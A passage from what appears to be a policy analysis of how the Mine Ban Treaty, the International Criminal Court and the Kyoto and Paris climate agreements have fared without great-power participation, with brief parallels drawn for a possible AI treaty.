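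The effect of substitutes is harder to separate from the treaty's influence. The United States has spent over $2 billion since the late 1990s on technologies to replace anti-personnel mines, according to Just Security. If those technologies made mines unnecessary, the treaty looks less important. But the government might not have spent the money without the stigma, and Bower counts the search for alternatives as one of its effects. Both accounts can be partly true, since a stigma would be easier to respect once the army had an alternative.

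The best rival explanation is that the United States did not need mines. After 1991 its forces mostly fought far from home, with control of the air, and often where they were trying to win over the population. They never had to hold a long front against a large army, as Ukraine did. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, gave the need to slow Russian forces as the reason for sending Ukraine mines. The US policy against transferring mines was then little more than two years old.

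Lack of need is therefore probably the main reason the United States has not used mines. It explains less well why the country stopped producing them, spent money on alternatives and gave them a special status even under its permissive policies. Bower's argument is more convincing for these peacetime choices than for what a government does when it, or a country it supports, is losing ground. As late as 2021, Just Security wrote that the more permissive American policy had not encouraged other states to return to mines, and that Myanmar was the only country actively using them.

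### Russia's war and the members next door

Russia has never joined the treaty, but its neighbours Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. All five have since left, the three Baltic states in December 2025 and the other two early in 2026. The Arms Control Association calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.

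The departing governments attributed the change to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That is a much better explanation than Russia's refusal to sign, which cannot by itself explain the change because it was the same in 2012 as in 2025. A minefield on the Finnish border would be meant to slow soldiers and vehicles, so it would be just as useful against an army that had no mines.

Russian membership might have helped if it had led Moscow to destroy its stockpile and made its promises more believable. But it would not have removed the fear of invasion that led some members to leave. A government willing to invade its neighbour might also have broken the treaty. The evidence fits the view that these members left more because of Russia's war than because Russia was outside the treaty.

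The war did not have this effect everywhere. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, as have most other European members. Governments near Russia judged the same threat differently, perhaps because of their geography or how much they valued the ban.

The withdrawals also help show whether members had given up only what they no longer wanted. Finland and Poland had to leave the treaty before they could legally produce mines, so by 2025 it was preventing something their governments wanted to do, though it may have constrained them little in 2012. They left through the treaty's own procedure instead of breaking it secretly.

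Ukraine, also a member, could not leave while it was at war. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for. The other members met in Geneva that December, without Ukraine, and affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor has reported Ukrainian use of anti-personnel mines since 2022. Ukraine also broke its promise never to acquire such mines when it accepted American transfers of them in 2024. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so it broke no treaty duty by sending them.

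At the Geneva meeting, members expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the final report did not reflect how serious the consequences were. Members could impose no stronger penalty, and the countries that left lost little beyond their good standing.

Most members have stayed in the treaty so far. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, bringing membership to 162, only four fewer than before the withdrawals.

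### Casualties and the goal

The treaty's purpose is to end the deaths and injuries that anti-personnel mines cause. Landmine Monitor counted about 25 casualties a day in 1999, when its records begin, and about nine a day in 2013. The figure then rose sharply with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Landmine Monitor 2026, as summarised in MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, or about 19 a day. That is the highest total since 2020 and 10 per cent more than in 2024.

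These figures are an imperfect measure of the treaty's effect. They include unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover, and improvised mines made by armed groups, which never signed it. They also depend on how well each country keeps records.

Half of the casualties in 2025 occurred in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents use mines, and 1,602 in Syria. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* gives 2024 figures of 2,029 for Myanmar and 1,015 for Syria. Syria's increase of 587 accounts for most of the worldwide rise of 650, while Myanmar's figure fell. Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, so the rise is due more to mines left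 from the earlier war than to new ones.

Even so, new mine use has spread. ABC News reports that Landmine Monitor 2026 found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in more than ten other countries. There was also evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, but the researchers could not confirm who had laid them.

Members also set a goal of finishing clearance by 2025, which they missed by a wide margin. Landmine Monitor researcher Katrin Atkins told UN News (2025) that 2030 seems to be the new target date. Most of the remaining work in member countries requires money, equipment and safe access to the land, none of which depends on a great power joining the treaty.

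Members could clear most of their own land and destroy their own stocks of mines without the United States, Russia or China, and many did. They could not end the use of mines everywhere while Russia kept using them. That goal also depends on Myanmar, which is not a great power but has had more recorded casualties than any other country for three years in a row.

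## Jurisdiction without custody: the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court holds trials, but it can claim authority over far more people than its members can arrest. A country can clear its own minefields without help, but a criminal court needs a defendant, who may be in a country that has no duty to hand them over.

### How the court reaches nationals of non-parties

The court can try nationals of its members, and anyone accused of a crime on a member's territory, whatever their nationality. A state outside the court can also accept its jurisdiction, according to *The International Criminal Court*, an explainer on the website JusticeInfo. Ukraine did this years before it joined in 2025, so judges could issue a warrant for the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in March 2023. The court could investigate Americans who had served in Afghanistan, and Israeli leaders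 over the war in Gaza, because Afghanistan and Palestine were members.

The International Criminal Court can have jurisdiction over a crime even if only part of it takes place in a member country. Myanmar never joined the court, but its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, which is a member. In 2019 judges allowed an investigation because the deportation ended in Bangladesh. An AI treaty could use the same principle to claim authority over harm in a member country caused by a system trained in a country that hasn't joined.

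American governments of both parties have objected that a treaty cannot subject their citizens to a court that the United States never accepted. The court's defenders usually reply that it tries individuals and imposes no duty on their governments. Afghanistan could try a foreigner for a murder in Kabul, so it could pass that power to an international court. The United States answers that its agreement with Afghanistan kept American troops out of Afghan courts, so Afghanistan had no such power over them to pass on. The defenders' reply is strongest for ordinary visitors and weakest for serving heads of state, who are normally immune from foreign courts. However, the court's judges have ruled that this immunity does not protect heads of state in The Hague.

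The members made one exception, which bars the court from trying nationals of non-parties for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case. Putin's warrant therefore covers the deportation of Ukrainian children, not the invasion itself.

The Security Council can refer crimes in any country to the court, including countries that have not joined it, but any permanent member, including the United States, Russia and China, can veto a referral. The council has made two referrals, on the Darfur region of Sudan in 2005 and on Libya in 2011. Russia and China vetoed a third, on Syria, in 2014.

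### From a warrant to a verdict

Investigators need to enter a country to interview witnesses and collect documents, and a hostile government can keep them out. Governments also hold much of the best evidence, such as intercepted calls. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, said in *Presentation of the Court’s Annual Report to the United Nations* (2026) that the UN had directly supported 61 of the court's field missions.

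The court has no police, so it relies on states to carry out its warrants. Member states must arrest and surrender suspects, but non-members have no such duty unless the Security Council imposes one. In *High-Profile Targets, Empty Courtrooms?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Maria Crippa recalls that Antonio Cassese, who presided over the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, called that tribunal a "giant without arms and legs" that needed state authorities as artificial limbs.

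Most cases stop at this point if nobody makes an arrest, because the court does not hold trials without the defendant. Judges can still confirm charges in a suspect's absence, as they did in November 2025 against Joseph Kony, a Ugandan rebel leader the court has wanted since 2005.

Members also fund the court, and they approved about €63 million for the prosecutor's office for 2026. The court needs banks to pay its staff and suppliers, and software to store its evidence. American companies provide some of both the banking and the software.

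### The record in late 2026

*International Criminal Court case tracker*, a public spreadsheet, listed 77 known defendants on 12 November 2026, counting one man twice. The court had convicted 15. Another 27 no longer faced charges, for reasons such as death or acquittal. Two were in custody or under a summons, and 33 were at large, though some may be dead.

All the court's convictions arose from conflicts in Africa, and several were for witness tampering, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. The same source lists more than 60 arrest warrants and nine summonses since the court began. The court's 2025 calendar forecast 80 days of trial hearings, compared with an average of 369 over the previous eight years, excluding 2020.

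At least six of the defendants are senior Russian officials, including Putin, whom the court wants over the war in Ukraine, and none of them is in custody. The court has not announced any warrant for an American or Chinese national. Two other warrants named Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and his former defence minister. Israel is not a great power, but the United States protects it.

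Akane reported in November 2026 that six members had given notice of withdrawal during the court's latest reporting year and that a seventh had since taken steps to leave, so membership will fall from 125 as the withdrawals take effect. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad had announced by September that they were leaving. American pressure partly explains the departures. Chad's foreign minister cited a July phone call in which a US official asked the country to reconsider its membership. But Quell also describes a leadership crisis at the court, which had ousted its chief prosecutor.

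### Two Libyans and a president

The court wants two Libyans, Khaled El Hishri and Osama Elmasry Njeem, for crimes in Libya. Libya is not a member, so the court's jurisdiction comes from the Security Council's referral. The court kept both warrants secret until the arrests. Germany arrested El Hishri and surrendered him on 1 December 2025, and his trial is due to open in May 2027.

Italy arrested Elmasry in Turin on 19 January 2025. Two days later it reportedly released him and took him back to Libya without consulting the court, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Key ICC Developments H1 2025*. Crippa notes that Italy has close ties with the government in Tripoli. The court's judges found that Italy had violated its obligations and referred the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body, which can do little more than criticise.

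The two suspects had the same nationality, and the court had the same legal claim to both. Their cases ended differently because two members made different choices. No great power had to intervene for one of the cases to fail.

No member can arrest Putin in Russia, so the warrant for his arrest matters only when he travels. Mongolia, a member that buys nearly all its fuel from Russia, let him visit in 2024 and did not arrest him. In March 2026 judges referred a member to the Assembly for failing to arrest him when he visited. The warrant has still had some effect, since in 2023 Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member, and took part by video.

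A leader's protection can also end. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while it was a member. In March 2025 Philippine authorities arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, whom the court accuses of crimes against humanity, and sent him to The Hague. His trial was due to open on 30 November 2026. Crippa attributes the arrest to a personal feud within the government more than to any commitment to the court. The arrest is therefore weak evidence that states obey the court, but it is a good reason to think that a warrant for a sitting leader has some value.

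An AI treaty that made executives personally liable would mostly have the same problem the ICC has with Putin, because the people who run American and Chinese developers could stay in their own countries. It is easier to enforce rules against a company than against a president if the company has assets and customers in member countries.

### Absence and obstruction

China has stayed outside the court without campaigning against it. The court can't reach suspects or evidence in China, but it remains free to work elsewhere. Russia has gone further. Besides sheltering its own officials, it convicted nine of the court's elected officials in absentia in December 2025, with sentences of three and a half to fifteen years. The convictions may intimidate judges and make travel riskier for them, but Russia supplies little that the court needs from day to day.

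The United States has at times been more useful to the court than many members. It abstained on the Darfur referral, which it could have vetoed, and voted for the one on Libya. In 2013 it offered rewards for Kony and two of his commanders. The same year Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, walked into the US embassy in Rwanda, and American officials helped transfer him to The Hague. In 2015 American troops held Dominic Ongwen, one of Kony's commanders, before he was sent to the court. Judges later convicted Ntaganda and Ongwen.

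The Darfur referral took twenty years to produce its first conviction. In October 2025, judges found Ali Muhammad Abd-Al-Rahman, a former militia commander, guilty of 27 counts. He had surrendered in the Central African Republic, a member of the court. American help mattered in these cases, but no great power wanted to protect the suspects.

The present US administration is trying to stop the court from working at all. It began sanctioning individual judges and prosecutors in February 2025, and sanctioned the whole institution on 9 October 2026. Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) reports that the measures cut the court off from dollars and from American banks and technology companies, and give those companies six months to end their business with it. The campaign group DAWN (2026), which is challenging the US government in court, warns that European banks may also drop the ICC because they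 fear the US government.

Unlike a refusal to hand over suspects, these measures can disrupt cases that have nothing to do with the United States. If a prosecutor loses access to a bank account or an evidence database, work on Sudan suffers as well as work on Gaza. The US Treasury exempted some telecommunications and business software, so part of the court's computing now depends on American permission. The court has an initiative called Operation Tech Autonomy, presumably meant to reduce that dependence.

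Members have responded mostly with statements. Eight American allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, issued a joint statement of disagreement. The European Union has a blocking statute that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions, but the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", and the EU had not used it to protect the court when the sanctions were announced. Members also moved their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague because US sanctions and visa restrictions would have limited who could attend (Assembly of States Parties, 2026).

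### Whether the court works or only survives

On a favourable reading of this record, the court works wherever its members have custody of the accused. Abd-Al-Rahman's conviction supports this reading, since Sudan never joined the court and the great powers played no part in his surrender. Bower, whose study of the landmine ban also covered the court, concluded in 2017 that going ahead without the great powers had not, on balance, harmed the prosecution of atrocities. But according to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower also found that the court relies on states' resources far more than the mine ban does, which makes it easier for powerful states to obstruct. Recent events fit that warning better than Bower's overall conclusion.

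On a less favourable reading, the court survived because it could not act against powerful states. For most of its first two decades it tried African rebels and militia leaders, and the United States tolerated this or helped. Washington first sanctioned court officials in 2020, over the investigation in Afghanistan, and imposed much harsher measures after the court issued warrants for Israeli leaders. Lee (2026) quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

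This second reading better explains why the United States left the court alone for so long, but not why the court pursued Putin and Netanyahu when easier suspects would have been safer. The favourable reading also needs correcting, because Italy had a suspect in custody and sent him home. The cases fit a narrower claim, that the court works when a member holds the suspect and would lose little by handing him over.

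The convictions are also limited evidence of the treaty's effect on its members. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo asked the court to investigate conflicts in which their governments were fighting rebels, so helping in those cases required little sacrifice. South Africa's position in 2023 is stronger evidence, because it wanted Putin at the summit and did not want to arrest him, and without the treaty it would have had no obligation to do so. The United States, which is not a party, cooperated with the court for some years and then reversed course.

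The Rome Statute's stated goal is to end impunity for the gravest crimes. The court doesn't need every great power's support for every trial, and it can convict a Sudanese commander whether or not Russia is a member. But it needs Russia's cooperation to enforce the law against anyone Russia shelters at home, and the same is true of the United States and China. Without these three countries, the court can reduce impunity as long as it can still pay its staff, but it cannot end it.

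## Total effort without the largest emitter: Kyoto and Paris

The effect of a climate treaty depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so an increase in one large country can cancel the cuts made by many small ones. A court, by contrast, can reach a just verdict in one case even if it fails in others.

The United States is outside both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, which address the same problem with very different designs. Comparing them does not isolate the effect of design, however, because other conditions also changed between the two treaties. Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, point out that renewable energy became much cheaper and that the American share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions fell from 22 per cent in 1997 to 14 per cent in 2015.

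### Kyoto's double threshold

The Kyoto Protocol committed industrialised countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level during 2008–2012. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) lists the individual targets. The European Union had to cut emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could exceed its 1990 level. China and other developing countries could join without accepting any limit.

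The treaty set two conditions for entering into force, which the United Nations reproduces in its record of ratifications. At least 55 states had to ratify. They also had to include industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A table in UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997), a record of the UN climate convention, gives each country's share: 36.1 per cent for the United States, 17.4 for Russia, 8.5 for Japan, 7.4 for Germany, 3.3 for Canada and 2.1 for Australia. The tonnages behind those percentages lead to these results:

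| States that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions that remains | Can the treaty enter into force? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

The United States could not block the treaty by itself, but its refusal left the others only 8.9 percentage points to spare. Russia, the only remaining country with a larger share than that, could now block the treaty alone. If the United States had ratified, the treaty could easily have taken effect without Russia.

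Japan, at 8.5 per cent, fell just short of having the same power, although many accounts credit it with that power. If the United States and Japan had been the only countries to stay out, the rest would have cleared the threshold by 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Denmark emitted 52 million tonnes, so adding its refusal would have stopped the treaty. Japan therefore needed a partner to block the treaty, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand were likely ones. Those three could not have blocked it without Japan, even together.

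Australia's refusal to ratify Kyoto would have made Japan pivotal on its own, but it came the day after Japan ratified. In August 2001 the Australian prime minister, John Howard, was still saying that his country would decide according to its national interest, The Japan Times reported in *National interests to dictate Kyoto ratification* (2001). CORDIS's *Australia rejects Kyoto Protocol* dates his refusal to 5 June 2002.

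The table understates Japan's bargaining power in 2001, since Australia had sided with the United States early on and Japanese negotiators could guess that it would not ratify. The table also overstates the bargaining power of the European Union, whose fifteen members produced about 24 per cent of the group's emissions and could have blocked the treaty as easily as Russia. They had promised to ratify with or without the Americans, so everybody knew they would not use their veto, and it gave them little bargaining power.

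### What the veto bought

Negotiators had left several rules for later when they adopted the treaty in 1997, and talks on them collapsed in The Hague in November 2000. Much of the dispute concerned two ways to meet a target without burning less fuel at home. The first was emissions trading, in which a country that emits less than its allowance sells the difference to another. Russia and Ukraine had a huge amount to sell, because their allowances matched their 1990 emissions and their industries had since shrunk. Critics called this surplus "hot air" because the buyer could emit more without the seller having to emit any less. The second was credit for carbon sinks, the forests and soils that absorb carbon dioxide, though they would have absorbed much of it anyway.

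The European Union wanted to limit the credit for sinks, cap trading so that countries made at least half of their effort at home, and punish countries that missed their targets. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001. In July, at a conference in Bonn, the Union gave way on most of these points to Japan, Russia, Canada and Australia. The Bonn deal set no cap on trading and gave generous credit for sinks. Japan, which cared most about penalties, got governments to postpone the decision on whether they would be legally binding.

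The day after the deal, Russia held up the conference to demand twice the sink credits it had just received. It got them at the next conference, in Marrakech that November. Russia also lacked the means to measure its sinks properly, so governments agreed that a country with poor sink records could still sell its surplus allowances. Dessai and colleagues judged that countries received sizable sink credits more or less just by asking.

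Even then, Russia delayed ratification. By March 2003, 105 countries had ratified, nearly twice the number required, but the industrialised countries among them accounted for only 43.9 per cent of emissions. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The treaty entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

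The United States had itself pressed for sink credits and unlimited trading in The Hague, so its absence did not create these demands. It said that it had accepted its 7 per cent target on the understanding that it could use sinks fully. If it had stayed, the Europeans would have faced a larger opponent asking for similar things. But they had refused those demands in November 2000 and accepted most of them eight months later, when another failure would probably have ended the treaty.

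An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if its entry into force required ratification by countries holding a set share of the world's compute. If the largest holder refused, the next largest could demand concessions in exchange for ratifying. The Mine Ban Treaty avoided this by requiring only a set number of ratifications.

### A simulation of the weakened treaty

*Climate Politics From Kyoto to Bonn* (Böhringer 2001) concluded that the American withdrawal and the Bonn concessions together would probably reduce Kyoto's effect on emissions to zero. A companion study, *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough* (Böhringer and Vogt), separates the effects of the two.

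They used a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which households and industries in every region respond to prices until all markets balance. They fitted it to trade and energy data for 1997 and projected it to 2010 using forecasts from the US Department of Energy. They then simulated different versions of the treaty and compared global emissions under each with forecast emissions without a treaty.

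| Version of the treaty | Change in global emissions in 2010 |
|---|---|
| United States in, original targets, no trading | −9.6% |
| United States out, original targets, no trading | −2.8% |
| United States out, sink credits, no trading | −2.3% |
| United States out, sink credits, free trading | −0.7% |
| United States in, sink credits, free trading | −4.4% |

So little remained because the sellers had more spare allowances than the buyers needed. After the concessions, Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to get 285 million tonnes of carbon below their forecast emissions, while the former communist countries expected to have 451 million tonnes to spare. The buyers could cover their whole shortfall with allowances that required no effort from anyone, and 166 million tonnes would be left over. The United States would have needed another 505 million tonnes, which would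 have turned the surplus into a shortage of 339 million tonnes and forced some countries to burn less fuel. The model still produces a reduction of 0.7 per cent without the United States because it treats the former Soviet countries as a monopolist that holds back some of its surplus to keep the price up.

The share of the loss attributed to the American exit depends on whether the exit or the concessions are counted first. The exit accounts for 6.8 of the 8.9 percentage points lost (about three-quarters) if it is counted first, but only 3.7 points (about two-fifths) if it is counted after the concessions. Either way, the United States mattered a great deal. It was functionally pivotal for a target of cutting global emissions by 4 per cent, because the weakened treaty could have reached that target with American participation but would have fallen far short otherwise.

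The model also helps explain why the other countries bargained so hard. When the United States left, the annual cost of the original treaty rose from $23 to $31 a head in Europe and from $53 to $67 in Japan, because both import much of their fuel and its price would fall less if Americans kept burning it. With sink credits and free trading, the cost dropped to $8 in Europe and $9 in Japan. In Canada, which exports fuel, it fell from $162 under the original treaty to $15 under the final one.

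Easier terms might not have kept the United States in. Böhringer and Vogt put the American cost at $49 per person even after the concessions, and argue that voters would not have paid it. Their evidence is thin, consisting of general opinion polls and a 1994 Swiss survey in which people offered about $17. Other polls at the time found that most Americans wanted to join Kyoto. The Senate's position is better evidence. Before the Kyoto conference, it had resolved by 95 votes to none to reject any treaty that did not also bind developing countries. The exemption that let China join Kyoto without a limit therefore helped keep the United States out.

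Böhringer and Vogt ran their model a thousand times with different assumptions about how strongly trade, energy demand and fuel supply respond to prices, and the treaty's estimated effect hardly changed. All of these runs used the same forecast of economic growth and assumed that governments would do no more than their targets required. They also left out the credits that rich countries could earn by paying for projects in developing countries. The simulation is therefore strong evidence that the final rules required almost nothing of the members as a group, but weaker evidence of what the members would actually do.

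### What Kyoto's members did

The Kyoto Protocol is still in force and has 192 parties, but it no longer limits any country's emissions. Its first round of limits ended in 2012, and its second, in which Japan and Russia took no targets, ended in 2020.

The European Union and the other remaining members largely met their original Kyoto targets, according to research that Pickering and colleagues cite, but none raised its target to make up for the United States. Canada withdrew in 2011 rather than break the treaty, when it was clear that its emissions would exceed its limit. Its stated reasons included the absence of the United States and the lack of any limit on China. The remaining members' compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because the collapse of Soviet industry had pushed some countries' emissions below their targets before they signed, and the 2008 financial crisis helped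 others meet theirs.

The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr tried to isolate the effect of Kyoto targets in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), which compared 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Countries that accept targets may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions, so the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on a Kyoto target. Joining the court suggests a general willingness to accept treaties, but should not itself affect a country's emissions.

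They estimated that a Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making the goods it imports, did not fall. Countries with targets bought more of their carbon-intensive goods from countries without targets. These results imply leakage of around 100 per cent, far above Paltsev's range of 5 to 15 per cent.

Those figures are hard to reconcile. Paltsev's model predicted leakage from a treaty that had not yet taken effect, while Aichele and Felbermayr measured changes in trade. But the second study's data end in 2007, a year before the limits began to apply. China had also joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so its exports would have grown rapidly without Kyoto, and a statistical study cannot easily separate all of that growth from the treaty's effect. The true rate was probably between the two.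 Böhringer and Vogt add that leakage grows with the size of the members' cuts and with restrictions on emissions trading, so a treaty that requires only small cuts causes little leakage.

Members seem to have cut their domestic emissions more than the simulation assumed, but the world may still have gained little because some production moved abroad. Much of it went to China, a Kyoto member with no binding emissions limit, and the United States was not the main destination. A treaty can therefore have nearly universal membership and still leave most of the activity it targets unrestricted.

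Kyoto also had little visible effect on American conduct. Bush wrote that he took climate change "very seriously", and his government paid for research and set up voluntary partnerships. In May 2001 he published an energy plan that promoted oil and coal. American emissions fell later, but mainly because cheap natural gas replaced coal in power stations.

Kyoto's members reached the combined cut that the treaty had set for industrialised countries, though the Soviet collapse helped a great deal. Meanwhile, global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment.

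### Pledges in place of targets

Under the Paris Agreement, each member announces its target in a pledge called a nationally determined contribution and submits a new one every five years. The shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

Under the Paris Agreement, a member must prepare a pledge, publish it and keep one in place, but has no legal duty to achieve it. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct. The Paris compliance committee can only advise and help members. Kyoto's targets were obligations of result, and a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent.

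The Paris drafters had American politics in mind. Joining Kyoto required the Senate's consent, but a president could join Paris without it, as Barack Obama did in 2016. A later president could therefore also leave without it.

Donald Trump announced the first US exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. The agreement barred members from giving notice in its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired by then, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025).

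This time the United States is also leaving the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the convention and the IPCC. The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026).

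That second departure could last much longer. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that approval still counts. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, thinks the next president could reverse the withdrawal, but that a new two-thirds Senate vote would be nearly impossible to win.

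### What the American exit costs

When its second exit from the Paris Agreement took effect, the United States was the only country that had ever left, as ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* noted. Eight and a half years had passed since Trump first announced a withdrawal. Iran, Libya and Yemen had never joined.

In an October 2026 report, the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if countries carry out all their pledges, about 0.1°C more than it had projected a year before. It attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) quotes the report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, as saying that the change in US policy will probably add a tenth of a degree by the end of the century. The report's projection under current policies alone stayed at 2.8°C.

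A tenth of a degree is small compared with the remaining gap to 2°C, and the estimate appears to count only American emissions. If other governments promise less because the United States has left, its departure will cause more warming than that, but a projection can't show how much.

In 2025 alone, United States emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, as demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal. That was 70 per cent of the combined increase among countries whose emissions rose. Every other G20-sized economy either cut its emissions from fossil fuels or slowed their growth. Even so, the US increase was about 0.2 per cent of the world's 58.4 billion tonnes, and reductions elsewhere kept the world total roughly level.

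The other members' pledges are a bigger problem. These members were due to submit new pledges in 2025, with targets for 2035. According to AEA, only 64 parties had submitted or announced one by the end of that September. A year later, about two-thirds of all countries had done so. Carbon Brief reports that these pledges, if fully carried out, would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after exceeding it for some decades, would take a cut of 45 per cent.

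### Four predictions from 2017

Pickering and colleagues compared Kyoto and Paris in 2017 to predict how much harm the first American exit would do. They looked at four influences:

| Influence | Under Kyoto | What they expected under Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum for cutting emissions | Weak, since clean energy was expensive | Stronger, which limits the damage, though the need for rapid cuts makes any large absentee more harmful |
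| Rival forums | The United States set up its own | A serious rival is unlikely |
| Timing of the exit | Immediate, before the treaty was in force | Slow and easy to reverse, with the treaty already in force |
| Design of the treaty | Binding targets, which drove reluctant countries away | Reluctant countries stay in and do less |

The prediction about momentum has held up fairly well. Global emissions have grown by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate, and solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. These gains depend mainly on prices and domestic policy, which the American exit did not change in China or India. But the remaining members have not compensated for that exit. The European Union declined in 2017 to raise its target to do so, much as Kyoto's members had.

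Rival forums harmed Kyoto. After rejecting it, the United States organised the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, whose members made voluntary promises and avoided binding limits. The partnership achieved little and faded away, but while it lasted, it gave governments another place to be seen acting on climate change and cast doubt on whether the UN talks would produce Kyoto's successor.

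The first Trump administration planned an alliance to promote coal. In *Assessing the US Retreat from the Paris Agreement*, a follow-up article in Climate Policy, Pickering and colleagues judged that the alliance would do less damage than the partnership had, because more countries now wanted to phase out coal. American opposition has since included direct pressure. Bill Hare, who runs the research group Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press in 2026 that US diplomacy was trying to make other countries pull back. The United States can apply that kind of pressure without a rival institution, and the 2017 comparison barely covered it.

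Pickering and colleagues were right about the timing of the first US exit, but their argument would not have held for the second. The long delay in 2017 let governments wait for an election, which produced the result they hoped for. The drafters had applied that delay only to the agreement's early years, so the notice period in 2025 was one year and included no presidential election. A return now also depends on US membership of the convention.

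The first half of the prediction about design was that reluctant countries would stay in the Paris Agreement, and they did. In 2017 Turkey openly suggested it might not ratify, and Russia was delaying its decision. Both later joined, and Turkey hosted the annual UN climate conference in November 2026.

It is much harder to tell whether members did less because the United States left. Their pledges are too weak to meet the agreement's goal, but they already were in 2017, before any exit had taken effect. Many poor countries made part of their pledges conditional on foreign money, and American money has stopped. That could explain some missing effort in those countries, but not much in Europe, Japan or China, which produce far more of the world's emissions.

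The 2026 conference in Antalya does not support the argument, made by some analysts in 2017, that the Paris Agreement would do better without an obstructive United States in the room. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the hosts' main text failed after the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it for lacking clear language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Europeans and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on money. The two accounts differ on who was at fault, but both attribute the failure to a dispute between countries that remain in the agreement.

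The conference did settle some smaller matters. Around 80 countries also signed a separate promise to get 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member can block them, and groups of willing countries increasingly act alongside the convention as a result.

### Whether Paris lasts because it asks little

The case for this explanation is strong. Under Paris, a country in Canada's position in 2011 can miss its pledge and lose less standing than it would by leaving. Pickering and colleagues expected Australia to stay in and miss its pledge. Kyoto, too, entered into force only after its members had negotiated its requirements down to almost nothing.

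Low demands cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States left an agreement that could not force it to do anything. Trump objected that the agreement was unfair to the country, regardless of what it legally required. It was also uncertain whether everyone else would stay. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were reportedly reconsidering their membership in 2017, before they joined 17 other members of the G20 in calling the agreement irreversible.

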